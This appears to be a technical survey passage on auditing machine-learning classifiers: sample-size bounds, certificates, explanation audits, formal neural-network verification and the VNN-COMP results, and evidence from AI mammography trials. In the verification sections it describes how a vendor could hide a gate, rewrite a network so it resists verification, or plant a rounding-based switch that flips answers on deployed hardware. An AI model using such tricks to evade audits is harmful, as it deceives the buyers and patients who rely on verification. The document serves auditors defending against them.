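The minimax rate is the smallest error that any method can guarantee for every boundary of a given type. To see how it depends on the dimension, suppose a bank's classifier approves applicants whose income exceeds a cut-off, where the cut-off is a smooth function of the other n − 1 fields with bounded curvature. An auditor wants to predict the classifier's answer on all but a fraction e of the input space.

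Divide the space of the other fields into patches of width h. Within one patch, the cut-off can rise in a bump of height about h² without exceeding the curvature limit. The bump then has a volume of about h² × h^(n−1), or h^(n+1). If the auditor has far fewer than 1/h^(n+1) random inputs, most patches have none where a bump would be, so the auditor can't tell which patches have bumps. Together, the possible bumps take up a fraction of about h² of the space. Setting e = h² gives the number of random inputs needed:

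$$m\approx e^{-(n+1)/2}$$

An auditor who chooses the queries can place them where a bump might be, but still needs at least one per patch, or e^(−(n−1)/2) in total. Methods that fit the cut-off patch by patch come close to both figures, so these are the minimax rates up to constants and logarithmic factors. The table gives the numbers for e = 1%, without those factors.

| Input fields | Random inputs | Chosen queries |
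|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 20 | 10²¹ | 10¹⁹ |
| 3,072 | 10³⁰⁷³ | 10³⁰⁷¹ |

Choosing the queries reduces the number needed by a factor of 1/e, here 100, in every row. With two fields, this factor accounts for nearly all of the number needed without choosing, but with twenty the reduction makes no practical difference.

Assuming that the classifier is robust instead of smooth doesn't make the task easier. Lange and colleagues point out that a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many inputs that are all far apart. If the real inputs are this far apart, a classifier can give each one any answer and still be robust around all of them, so we can't infer its answers on the rest from its answers on a sample.

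Low intrinsic dimension helps much more. If the twenty fields of real loan applications vary in only five independent ways, the applications lie on a five-dimensional surface, and the table's row for five fields applies. The covering argument benefits even more. If the surface is a flat cube with sides of length 1, three points per axis are enough in the earlier example, so the auditor needs 3⁵ = 243 queries instead of 95 trillion. The auditor has to know the surface well enough to place queries on it. The certificate covers only inputs on or very near the surface, and an applicant who invents an unusual combination of answers can easily fall outside that region.

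### Proving a single prediction from past cases

If the correct rule is known to belong to a limited class, an auditor may be able to prove that one prediction is right without locating the rest of the boundary. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) defines a certificate for a prediction as a set of training cases for which every rule in the class that makes at most b mistakes on them gives the new input the predicted answer. The prediction is then correct if the true rule is in the class and at most b of those cases' labels are wrong.

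Take linear rules that approve an application x when a weighted sum of its n fields, w·x, is positive. Reverse the sign of every field in the refused training cases, so that any rule that fits the data gives all the cases z₁, z₂, … a non-negative sum. If the new application can be written as

$$x=\alpha_1z_1+\alpha_2z_2+\dots\quad\text{with every }\alpha_i\ge0$$

then w·x is also non-negative for every such rule, so none of them can refuse it. By a theorem of Carathéodory, at most n of the cases are needed. With twenty fields, a bank could justify an approval with no more than twenty past cases, even if it trained the classifier on a million.

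Other classes need much larger certificates. Suppose exactly one of N possible inputs should get the answer yes, but the auditor doesn't know which. Proving that a particular input is the one takes the labels of all N − 1 others. Blum and colleagues show that the worst-case size depends on the hollow star number. This is the size of the largest set of labelled cases that no rule in the class fits, but that some rule would fit if any one case were removed. If all the labels are correct, the largest certificate needed has one case fewer than this number. Allowing for b wrong labels makes the worst case at least b + 1 times as large. With b = 5, the twenty cases for a linear rule become at least 120.

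A certificate may also not exist for a given input, because the training data may be consistent with two answers. Blum and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds on how much data a certificate requires, and inputs close to the true boundary require more. If the class of possible classifiers is very flexible, the data are consistent with almost every answer. If the class includes all the circuits with one extra gate that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis describe, no set of other inputs can prove the answer for an untested one.

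### Checking the explanations that come with decisions

Some vendors give a simple explanation with each decision, for example that the bank approves nearly everyone with an income above £40,000 and no missed payments. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats each explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the classifier there. The auditor sees random applicants with their decisions and explanations, and estimates the share of explanations whose rule is wrong for too many applicants in its region.

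The number of applicants the auditor needs depends on the locality λ, the probability that a random applicant falls in the smallest of these regions, because the auditor can check an explanation only against other applicants in the same region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's method splits the applicants into two groups and uses one to check the explanations given to the other. It needs about 1/λ applicants, multiplied by a factor that depends on the required precision. They prove that no method can do much better for every classifier and explanation, since with far fewer applicants the auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time in some cases.

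In high dimensions, λ can be extremely small. In one of their examples, the inputs lie on three concentric spheres that are close together, and the classifier gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Suppose an input on the outer sphere is explained by a linear rule that applies in a ball around it. Either the rule is wrong for at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball, or a random input falls in the ball with probability at most 3^(1−n), where n is the number of dimensions. In the second case, an auditor working in 20 dimensions would need more than a billion random inputs to expect one in the ball. In 3,072 dimensions, the auditor would need about 10¹⁴⁶⁵.

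Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users who pool their decisions and explanations can't audit the explanations in typical high-dimensional settings, and that an independent auditor needs more access to the model. Query access helps if the region where an explanation's rule applies is explicit. An auditor can generate 299 applications uniformly at random from that region, and if the rule matches the classifier on all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rule is wrong on at most 1% of the region's volume. However, real applicants may be concentrated in that 1%.

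### What the auditor can check

The table lists the assumptions behind these results. For most of them, an auditor can find evidence that the assumption is false but can't establish that it is true.

| Assumption | What an auditor can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs follow a stated distribution | Whether a test gives different results on real and generated inputs | That later inputs will follow it too |
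| The score's slope is at most L | Whether any tested pair is steeper; with the parameters, a valid upper bound | With query access only, the slope between the tested points |
| The boundary is smooth | Whether the classifier is close to one with a small boundary | That there are no small islands |
| The inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface | What share of fresh inputs lie far from it | That nobody will submit inputs that lie elsewhere |
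| The true rule belongs to a known class | Whether any rule in the class fits the data | That the true rule is one of them |
| At most b labels are wrong | The labels of the cases in the certificate | The judgement of the experts who check them |

To check the last assumption for a certificate with twenty cases, experts need to re-examine only those twenty, not the whole training set.

Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, note that even with white-box access, meaning a full description of the model, a buyer can't in general verify that a model trained by an untrusted company is robust. They propose restricting what the company may deliver. Their training method for linear rules produces a classifier with a special structure that lets the buyer check that it is robust at most inputs. The check relies either on an unproved but widely believed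 conjecture about randomised algorithms or on the buyer carrying out part of the construction, which doesn't require the training data. In the second case, the check has a small chance of passing a classifier that isn't robust.

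## The case for formal verification, and its limits

Formal verification lets an auditor make a claim about every input in a region, including inputs that no sample would contain. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels. If each value can move by up to two levels in either direction, the image has up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, versions. For some networks and images, a program called a verifier can prove within ten seconds that the network gives all of these versions the same answer.

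The proof has no confidence level and doesn't depend on a distribution. It still holds if the hospital buys a new scanner or a loan applicant searches for a weak spot, as long as the input lies in the verified region. Tuning a classifier on the test set makes its measured error rate unreliable, but it doesn't weaken a proof about the finished classifier at those same inputs. Verification also handles hidden exceptions that testing misses. If a vendor adds a gate that responds to one pattern of answers, the gate's weights are among the parameters the verifier uses, so a verifier without bugs will either account for the gate or fail to find a proof.

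Formal verification requires white-box access, a precise statement of the property and enough computing time. As Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) describe in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, the auditor supplies the network, a condition that defines the region of inputs, and a condition on the output that describes a mistake. The verifier returns either a counterexample, which is an input that meets both conditions, or the verdict that no such input exists. In practice, it may also run out of time.

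### Three ways to bound a small network

Suppose a classifier approves an application when this score is positive:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-0.5$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so at the point (1, 1) the score is 2 − 0 − 0.5 = 1.5. The auditor wants to prove that the score stays positive when each coordinate changes by up to ε.

Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds on the value of each part of the network. For ε = 0.2, both inputs lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.6 and 2.4, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.4 and 0.4. After the ReLU, the first term is at least 1.6 and the second is at most 0.4. The score is therefore at least 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.7, which proves the claim for every point in the square.

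For ε = 0.5, the same steps give a lower bound of 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, which doesn't prove that the classifier makes a mistake or that it doesn't. The first term reaches its minimum of 1 only at (0.5, 0.5), and the second reaches its maximum of 1 only at (1.5, 0.5). The interval calculation combines the two extremes although no single input produces both. In a deep network, this slack builds up from layer to layer.

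Linear bounds keep track of how each term depends on the inputs. When x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is never above the straight line (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The first term is just x₁ + x₂, because that sum is always positive here. Putting both into the score gives

$$f\ \ge\ (x_1+x_2)-\tfrac12(x_1-x_2+1)-0.5\ =\ 0.5x_1+1.5x_2-1$$

The right-hand side is smallest at (0.5, 0.5), where it equals 0. This lower bound is tighter than −0.5 but still does not prove that the score is positive.

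Branch and bound splits the problem into cases. If x₁ − x₂ is zero or negative, the second term vanishes and the score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.5. If x₁ − x₂ is positive, the score is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₂ − 0.5, which is also at least 0.5. The minimum over the square is therefore 0.5, which completes the proof.

| Method | Lower bound on the score | At ε = 0.2 | At ε = 0.5 | Proves the score positive for ε below |
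|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.5 − 4ε | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.375 |
| Linear bounds | 1.5 − 3ε | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Splitting into cases | 1.5 − 2ε | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

No method can do better than the last row, because the point (0.25, 0.25) has a score of exactly zero and lies on the decision boundary.

### Sound and complete methods

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Intervals and linear bounds are sound, but they are not complete because both fail to prove a true property at ε = 0.5. Branch and bound can be both sound and complete, given unlimited time. Once it has split every unit that could be either active or inactive, the network is linear in each case, and standard methods find the exact minimum.

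A search for adversarial perturbations that reports "robust" whenever it finds none is complete but not sound. It will never reject a robust classifier, but it will pass many fragile ones. An auditor should care more about soundness, because an unsound method can certify a bad classifier, while an incomplete one leaves some good classifiers uncertified.

The number of cases can double with each split, so 50 undecided units could produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Verifiers avoid most of them by computing linear bounds for each case and splitting it further only if those bounds can't decide it. The fastest verifiers also adjust the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds and process many cases at once on a graphics processor.

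No known method avoids exponential growth in running time on every network. Szász and colleagues note that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a fast method for all of them would also solve many hard search problems. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of yes-or-no answers satisfies a long list of conditions such as "a, b or c is true". With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a single unit, ReLU(1 − a − b − c), can represent that condition. It outputs 0 if at least one of the three is 1, and 1 if all are 0. A few more units rule out answers between 0 and 1. Finding an input that satisfies every condition is then a verification problem.

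However, worst-case hardness is a poor guide to how hard a particular network is to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. A 100-variable problem has about 10³⁰ possible true/false assignments, but four tools solved all 100 problems within time limits averaging 100 seconds per problem.

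The difficulty of verification also depends on how the developer writes the network. Another set of problems in the competition came from a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more undecided units. Two tools still solved all 120 of these problems, but a vendor could use this kind of rewriting to make a network harder to verify without changing any of its answers.

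### What verifiers could do in 2026

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, whose main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The average limit ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes across problem sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. A deliberately minimal tool that tries an attack and then linear bounds, without splitting, solved 46%.

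In the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 problems, or 95%. The participating teams voted several harder sets into the main track in 2026, so that year's slightly lower share isn't a sign of decline. The table compares α,β-CROWN's results on sets that appeared in both years, though some of the individual problems differed.

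| Problems | Inputs | Parameters | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
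| ImageNet photographs, VGG16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 100% | 100% |

How hard a network is to verify depends more on its type than its size. Transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters were harder to verify than VGG16, a convolutional network with 138 million. But the VGG16 set has only 18 problems, and some of them allow changes to just one pixel.

An auditor shouldn't read these percentages as the share of a product's inputs that a verifier could certify. A problem also counts as solved if the verifier finds a counterexample. The people who set the CIFAR-100 problems left out images that a basic method could verify, to make the test harder. But almost a third of all the problems in 2026 came from sentence classification, whose tiny networks are easier to verify. Without those problems, α,β-CROWN's share falls from 94% to 91%.

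### When a verifier is wrong

Verifiers are complicated programs and can have bugs. For most competition problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organisers can show that a claimed proof is false only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT was credited with proving all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have found a better method for transformers, but it solved far fewer of the CIFAR-100 problems than α,β-CROWN did, and the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other sets. The people who set the transformer problems had removed most images with known counterexamples, and warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's 200 proofs therefore need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

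*SoundnessBench* (2024) offers a better test. It plants 206 counterexamples in 26 networks, training them to be wrong on a few chosen inputs and robustly right on most others so that ordinary attacks would miss the mistakes. A verifier is wrong if it claims to have proved a property that one of these counterexamples violates.

The competition uses its own version of this test. In 2025, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50 properties, but NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved and CORA reported 18. In 2026, 14 of the 60 properties appear to be true. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers that year, α,β-CROWN gave one, and Vibecheck, PyRAT and CORA gave none. The published counts for 2026 don't separate false proofs from counterexamples that failed the organisers' check. CORA's lack of wrong answers is less impressive because it left every problem with a planted counterexample unsolved.

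An auditor can reduce the risk by running two verifiers written by different teams. A stronger safeguard is for the verifier to output a step-by-step proof, which a much simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Rounding errors

The calculations above treat every number as exact, but computers round. In standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0, because the computer can't store 2⁵³ + 1. The same sum in a different order, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, comes out as 1. The order in which a machine adds numbers depends on its hardware and software, and may vary from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish the theoretical network, which uses exact arithmetic, from the deployed network that a hospital runs. Even verifiers that allow for rounding in their own calculations prove statements about the theoretical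 network.

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of their additions, and every verifier they tested failed to bound what the deployed networks did. A vendor could use a sum like the one above as a switch to swap the classes, by arranging for it to equal 1 in exact arithmetic and 0 on the hospital's machine.

Without sabotage, rounding matters mainly when a score is very close to zero. In the worked example, a tiny error could make the linear bound of exactly 0 positive or negative. Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another. On the CIFAR-100 problems in 2025, the organisers at first credited the tool NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples. There were 200 problems, so at least 19 counted as both proved and disproved. When the organisers allowed counterexamples a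 tolerance of one millionth, NNV received 19 penalties.

The organisers changed the rules for 2026. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted region, and they run it in one fixed software environment. If it misses the required output by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result can't discredit another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the chosen environment.

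An auditor can protect against ordinary rounding by requiring a proof that the score stays above some small margin instead of above zero. The margin doesn't protect against a deliberate switch, whose effect can be as large as the vendor likes. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as one way to get proofs that hold for the deployed network.

Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems of this kind, with a limit of 900 seconds each. Across seven tools, about 12% of the verdicts were correct, 3% were wrong and the rest were inconclusive. On this evidence, the approach isn't yet reliable enough for an auditor to use.

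### Proofs at sampled inputs

Most proofs about image classifiers concern the neighbourhood of one test image. 10,000 such proofs, each allowing changes of up to 2/255 per value, cover only about 10⁻⁵⁵³⁹ of the 3,072-dimensional cube of possible images. The auditor still needs sampling to draw conclusions about future images.

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 scans at random from D and a verifier proves local robustness at 900 of them. By the same Clopper-Pearson calculation as for an error rate, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that

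$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\,\forall x':\ \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\Rightarrow F(x')=F(x)\,\big]\ \ge\ 0.88$$

The verifier establishes the "for every x′" inside the brackets, and sampling establishes the 0.88 outside them.

This combined certificate is much stronger than the result of a failed attack, because no attack within distance ε can succeed on a scan that has a correct proof. The auditor can retry the 100 remaining scans with a longer time limit or another verifier, and add any new proofs to the count. Retrying is valid here because the number of attempts doesn't affect whether a scan is robust, whereas repeating an error-rate audit until the classifier passes would invalidate the result. But the auditor must fix the classifier and ε beforehand.

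Counterexamples set an upper limit on the share of robust scans. If the verifier finds counterexamples for 60 of the 100 remaining scans and runs out of time on the other 40, that share is probably between 88% and 95%.

The certificate depends on the same conditions as any test-set bound, and up to 12% of future scans may lie near the decision boundary. Even proofs at every test scan would not rule out such scans, because the cases that Bastounis and colleagues constructed can still fail on rare future inputs. If the developer trained the classifier on the test scans, each proof would remain valid, but the classifier might be more robust at those scans than at new ones, in which case the 0.88 would be too high.

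Ladner and colleagues give figures for six networks trained to be easier to verify. For each network, the verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. The table shows the four CIFAR-10 networks, with certified accuracy based on the verifier's proofs.

| Network | Largest change per value | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
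| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

If the images were a fresh random sample, the first row would give a 95% lower bound of about 65% for new images. The true certified accuracy on the tested images could be anywhere from 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network and from 60.3% to 74.6% for the wide one, so these results don't establish which is more robust. Training for robustness to larger changes also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The networks trained for changes of 8/255 misclassify more than 40% of them, which would rule these networks out for most purposes.

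A hospital could also run the verifier on each new scan, to get a proof for that patient's scan instead of an 88% chance that one exists. The classifier's answer could still be wrong, because the proof only shows that it is stable. With a limit of 100 seconds per scan, 50,000 scans a year would take one machine at most 58 days, which is practical for small networks.

### What a global proof would need

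Verifiers can replace sampling altogether when the network has few inputs and the property covers the whole region of interest. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, and their properties cover large regions rather than small neighbourhoods of test points. Early attempts to verify these properties took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. Another twelve problems involve checking whether a controller's safety guarantee holds for every state of a system with two to six dimensions. Three tools solved all twelve and found that half of the guarantees were false.

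In a small box around one image, many ReLU units are always positive or always negative, so the verifier doesn't have to split them. Large regions are difficult because far more units could take either sign, and over the full range of pixel values, most could. Dividing the input space into smaller boxes works well with five inputs, where halving every axis gives only 32 boxes, but not with thousands of inputs.

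Many global properties also compare two inputs. To prove that age never affects a loan decision, the verifier has to consider two copies of the network whose inputs differ only in age. Until recently the competition's standard file format couldn't express this, but a version released in 2026 can. One of the first sets of problems to use it contains 50 monotonicity properties of the collision-avoidance networks, each stating that raising a given input never moves the output in the wrong direction. Four tools disproved all 50. A bank that wants such a property will therefore probably have to train its network to have it.

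A loan classifier with twenty fields lies between these examples and an image classifier. A global proof may be possible if the network is small. Global robustness would also require giving the classifier the option to abstain, as Leino and colleagues propose.

### Who writes the specification

A verifier can prove only properties that someone has written as formulas. Engineers can write these for some systems. For example, one set of competition problems concerns networks that plan the flow of electricity through a grid, and the formulas come from physical laws and equipment limits. A hospital cannot prove that its classifier detects every tumour, because there is no formula for exactly which scans contain one. Such a formula would itself be a perfect classifier, and the hospital could use it instead.

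Local robustness avoids this problem by taking the correct answer from a labelled example. A radiologist labels one scan as showing a tumour, and the specification requires the answer "tumour" for every input within ε of it. The proof relies on the radiologist's label and on the assumption that no change that small could remove the tumour. The proof doesn't cover a tumour that looks unlike any in the sample.

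The choice of ε can be abused, because almost any network will pass if ε is small enough. In one set of problems, a robot's camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties. This is a reasonable test of verifiers, but a buyer would learn very little about the robot from it. The auditor or regulator should therefore choose ε, based on the disturbances that the classifier will encounter.

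A specification can also cover more than its author intended. For the sentence-classification problems, researchers wrote variants of each sentence, turned every variant into a list of 30 numbers, and required the network to give the right answer throughout the smallest box containing all of them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. But a point in a box need not correspond to any sentence, so some of these failures may be impossible in use.

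Image generators can describe more realistic changes. One set of problems joins a generator to a classifier of handwritten digits. A few input numbers control how much the generator slants an image, and the verifier must cover all their values within a given range. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of the 72 properties and disproved the rest. A hospital could try the same with a generator that imitates patient movement or a different scanner, but the proof would cover only the images that the generator can produce.

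Amir and colleagues look for a property that can be verified without a formula for the right answer. They train several networks on the same task and use a verifier to find the largest disagreement between each pair over an entire region of inputs. Each query checks whether any input in the region makes the two outputs differ by at least α, and each result halves the range in which the largest disagreement can lie. They then repeatedly discard the networks that disagree most with the others, on the theory that good networks resemble one another while bad ones fail in different ways.

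In one experiment, Amir and colleagues trained 16 networks to balance a pole on a cart, then used the method to choose among them for a track about four times as long as the one used in training. The method kept three networks. When all 16 were tested on the longer track, only five did well, including the three the method had kept. Three networks picked at random would all have been good only 1.8% of the time. This is encouraging, but networks can agree and still be wrong. Networks that learn from the same scans can share a blind spot, and Back de Luca and Fountoulakis found some overlap in the errors of their separately trained addition checkers.

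AI now writes machine-checked proofs for ordinary software, including 123 open-source libraries described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). The same methods could help with learned classifiers indirectly, by verifying the code that loads and runs a network, or the verifier itself. Vibecheck's second place suggests that AI can also write good verifiers. But in ordinary software, people can usually state what they want, such as that the program never reads the wrong part of memory, and the structure of the code often suggests why it should be true. A trained network's weights offer much less of this structure, and the hospital still has no formula for a tumour. An AI system could propose one, but the hospital would have to test it on labelled scans, like any other classifier.

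## Medical classifiers: rare cases, small subgroups and new hospitals

The case for relying on a test set is strongest in settings like most hospitals, where inputs come from patients and scanners and nobody is trying to fool the classifier. But the disease is usually rare. A screening programme can test a classifier on 50,000 people and still have only a few hundred cases from which to estimate its miss rate, the share of people with the disease whom it fails to flag.

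### How many people an auditor has to test

Suppose 0.5% of the people a hospital screens have the disease, and the auditor wants to know the classifier's miss rate to within 5 percentage points. Only people with the disease count towards this estimate. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 738 of them, which means screening about 147,600 people. The number of cases also varies by chance, so an auditor who wants to be 95% sure of finding 738 would need to screen about 157,000.

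The requirement is lower if the auditor can assume a miss rate of about 20%. For a subgroup that makes up 5% of the people screened and has the same prevalence, every figure is twenty times larger.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | People with the disease | People screened | People screened, for a subgroup of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate to within 5 points, whatever it is | 738 | 147,600 | about 3 million |
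| Miss rate to within 5 points, if it is near 20% | about 250 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Miss rate of at most 5%, if the test finds no misses | 59 | 11,800 | 236,000 |

A hospital can't screen three million people for an audit, but it can test the classifier on patients already known to have the disease. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* used 13,896 mammograms (breast X-rays), 1,254 of them from women with breast cancer. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a random sample would need about 250,000 women to include that many cancers. This method gives a valid miss rate if the chosen cancers are representative of all cancers. It doesn't directly show what share of flagged women would have cancer in ordinary screening, because cancer was much more common in the sample, at 9%.

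### What the Swedish mammography trial measured

The largest randomised test of AI in breast screening is the MASAI trial in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The final groups had 53,043 and 52,872 women, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

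Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group (95% interval 76.4% to 84.2%) and 73.8% in the control group (68.9% to 78.3%). The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. Based on the interval-cancer rates, there were only about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, which is why the margin is about four points even with 53,000 women. By contrast, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, with a margin of only 0.1 points.

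The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. It did show that AI doesn't increase them by 20% or more, which is what the researchers had set out to test. For a 12% difference to be statistically significant, the trial would have needed about 570,000 women. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of that size, it would have needed about 1.2 million.

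Even the gain in detection took most of the trial to establish. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and screening without it found 5.1, a difference just short of significance. In the full trial, the rates were 6.4 and 5.0, and the difference was clearly significant.

The sensitivity figures also have a labelling problem. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, so a gap of 65 diagnosed cancers is unlikely to be pure chance. The AI group's count probably includes cancers of a kind that went undiagnosed in the control group during follow-up. If the control group also had 420 cancers, standard screening found only 62% of them, not 73.8%. Some of the extra cancers may also have been too slow-growing to ever cause harm. The AI group had about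 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. An auditor who measures a miss rate against later diagnoses is relying on labels that the screening itself influences.

### What the trial leaves open about single images

The trial is strong evidence that, in this programme, radiologists with this AI find more cancers than two radiologists without it. It didn't test the classifier alone, and it doesn't show how close any one mammogram lies to the decision boundary. The measured sensitivity reflects ordinary differences in exposure or positioning. But a fault that affects one mammogram in 50,000 has a 35% chance of not occurring in the AI group, and if it did cause one more missed cancer, nobody would notice it among the 82 interval cancers.

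The workflow limits the damage from such a fault. When a mammogram from a woman with cancer wrongly gets a 9 instead of a 10, one radiologist reads it instead of two. A hospital that let the software clear mammograms without a radiologist would need much stronger evidence about the low scores. In the Norwegian sample, 26 of the 1,254 cancers had the lowest score, so at 95% confidence between 1.4% and 3.0% of such cancers get that score. The large sample makes this interval narrow, but the hospital can't use it to identify which women with a score of 1 have cancer.

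### Groups that the average hides

In the Norwegian sample, the AI gave its top score to 79.9% of all cancers, but the share was 92.7% for cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 40.0% for interval cancers. A developer who tested only on screen-detected cancers would have reported a figure almost 13 points too high. No classifier could find every interval cancer, because some are invisible on the earlier mammogram, but a second opinion would be most valuable for this group. The hospital can't set the group aside in advance, because it can take up to two years to learn who belongs to it.

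Similar error rates can also come from very different errors. When the AI's threshold was set to match the first radiologist's false positive rate, the AI found 68.3% of the cancers and the radiologist found 68.6%. Yet 69 of the screen-detected cancers had an AI score below 10. Both radiologists had considered 48 of these suspicious, and only one had picked out the other 21. The AI's decision boundary evidently differs from the radiologists'.

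Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age and breast density, and held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue. Even this trial is too small to measure sensitivity precisely in smaller subgroups. A subgroup that makes up 5% of the women would have about 21 cancers in the AI group. If screening found 17 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 58% to 95%, so a serious weakness in that subgroup could easily go unnoticed.

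### New hospitals and new versions

Results from one screening programme are only a rough guide to the next. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares three prospective trials. In MASAI, AI raised the number of cancers found by 29%. In ScreenTrustCAD, where AI replaced one of two radiologists, the increase was 4%. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram, it was 13.8%. The pooled increase is 13%, with a 95% interval from 17% fewer cancers to 55% more. About 70% of the variation between the trials is due to something other than chance, and the review advises against using the pooled figure because the trials were designed to answer different questions. The differences may reflect how each programme used the AI rather than how well the classifier worked on new scanners and patients.

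Outside these trials, *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose with AI from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens in Denmark and from 5.7 to 6.7 in a German study of 463,094 women. The false-alarm rate also fell in Denmark, from 2.39% to 1.63%, whereas in MASAI it was the same with and without AI. So there is good evidence that AI-supported reading helps in several countries, but it is hard to predict how much it will help at a new hospital.

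The miss rate can change even if the classifier detects each type of cancer as well as before. About 24% of the cancers in the Norwegian sample were interval cancers, and a programme that screened less often would have a larger share of them. If the share were 40%, the classifier would give its top score to 72% of cancers instead of 80%, even with the same scanners.

A new hospital can check the classifier on its own patients, but slowly. If it screened 20,000 women a year and 0.5% of them had cancer, it would have about 100 cancers a year. If the classifier missed 20 of those, the 95% interval for its miss rate would be 13% to 29%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 80.5% to 75.5%, the hospital would need about 520 cancers, which would take more than five years of screening. It would then have to wait for the last interval cancers to appear.

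The new hospital can check for changes in the inputs much sooner, because this doesn't require labels. In MASAI, about 10% of examinations got the top score. If 14% of the new hospital's first 2,000 mammograms do, the difference is too large to be chance, and someone should find out why before the hospital relies on the scores. A share near 10% is only mildly reassuring, because 2,000 mammograms contain about ten cancers, too few to affect the share much.

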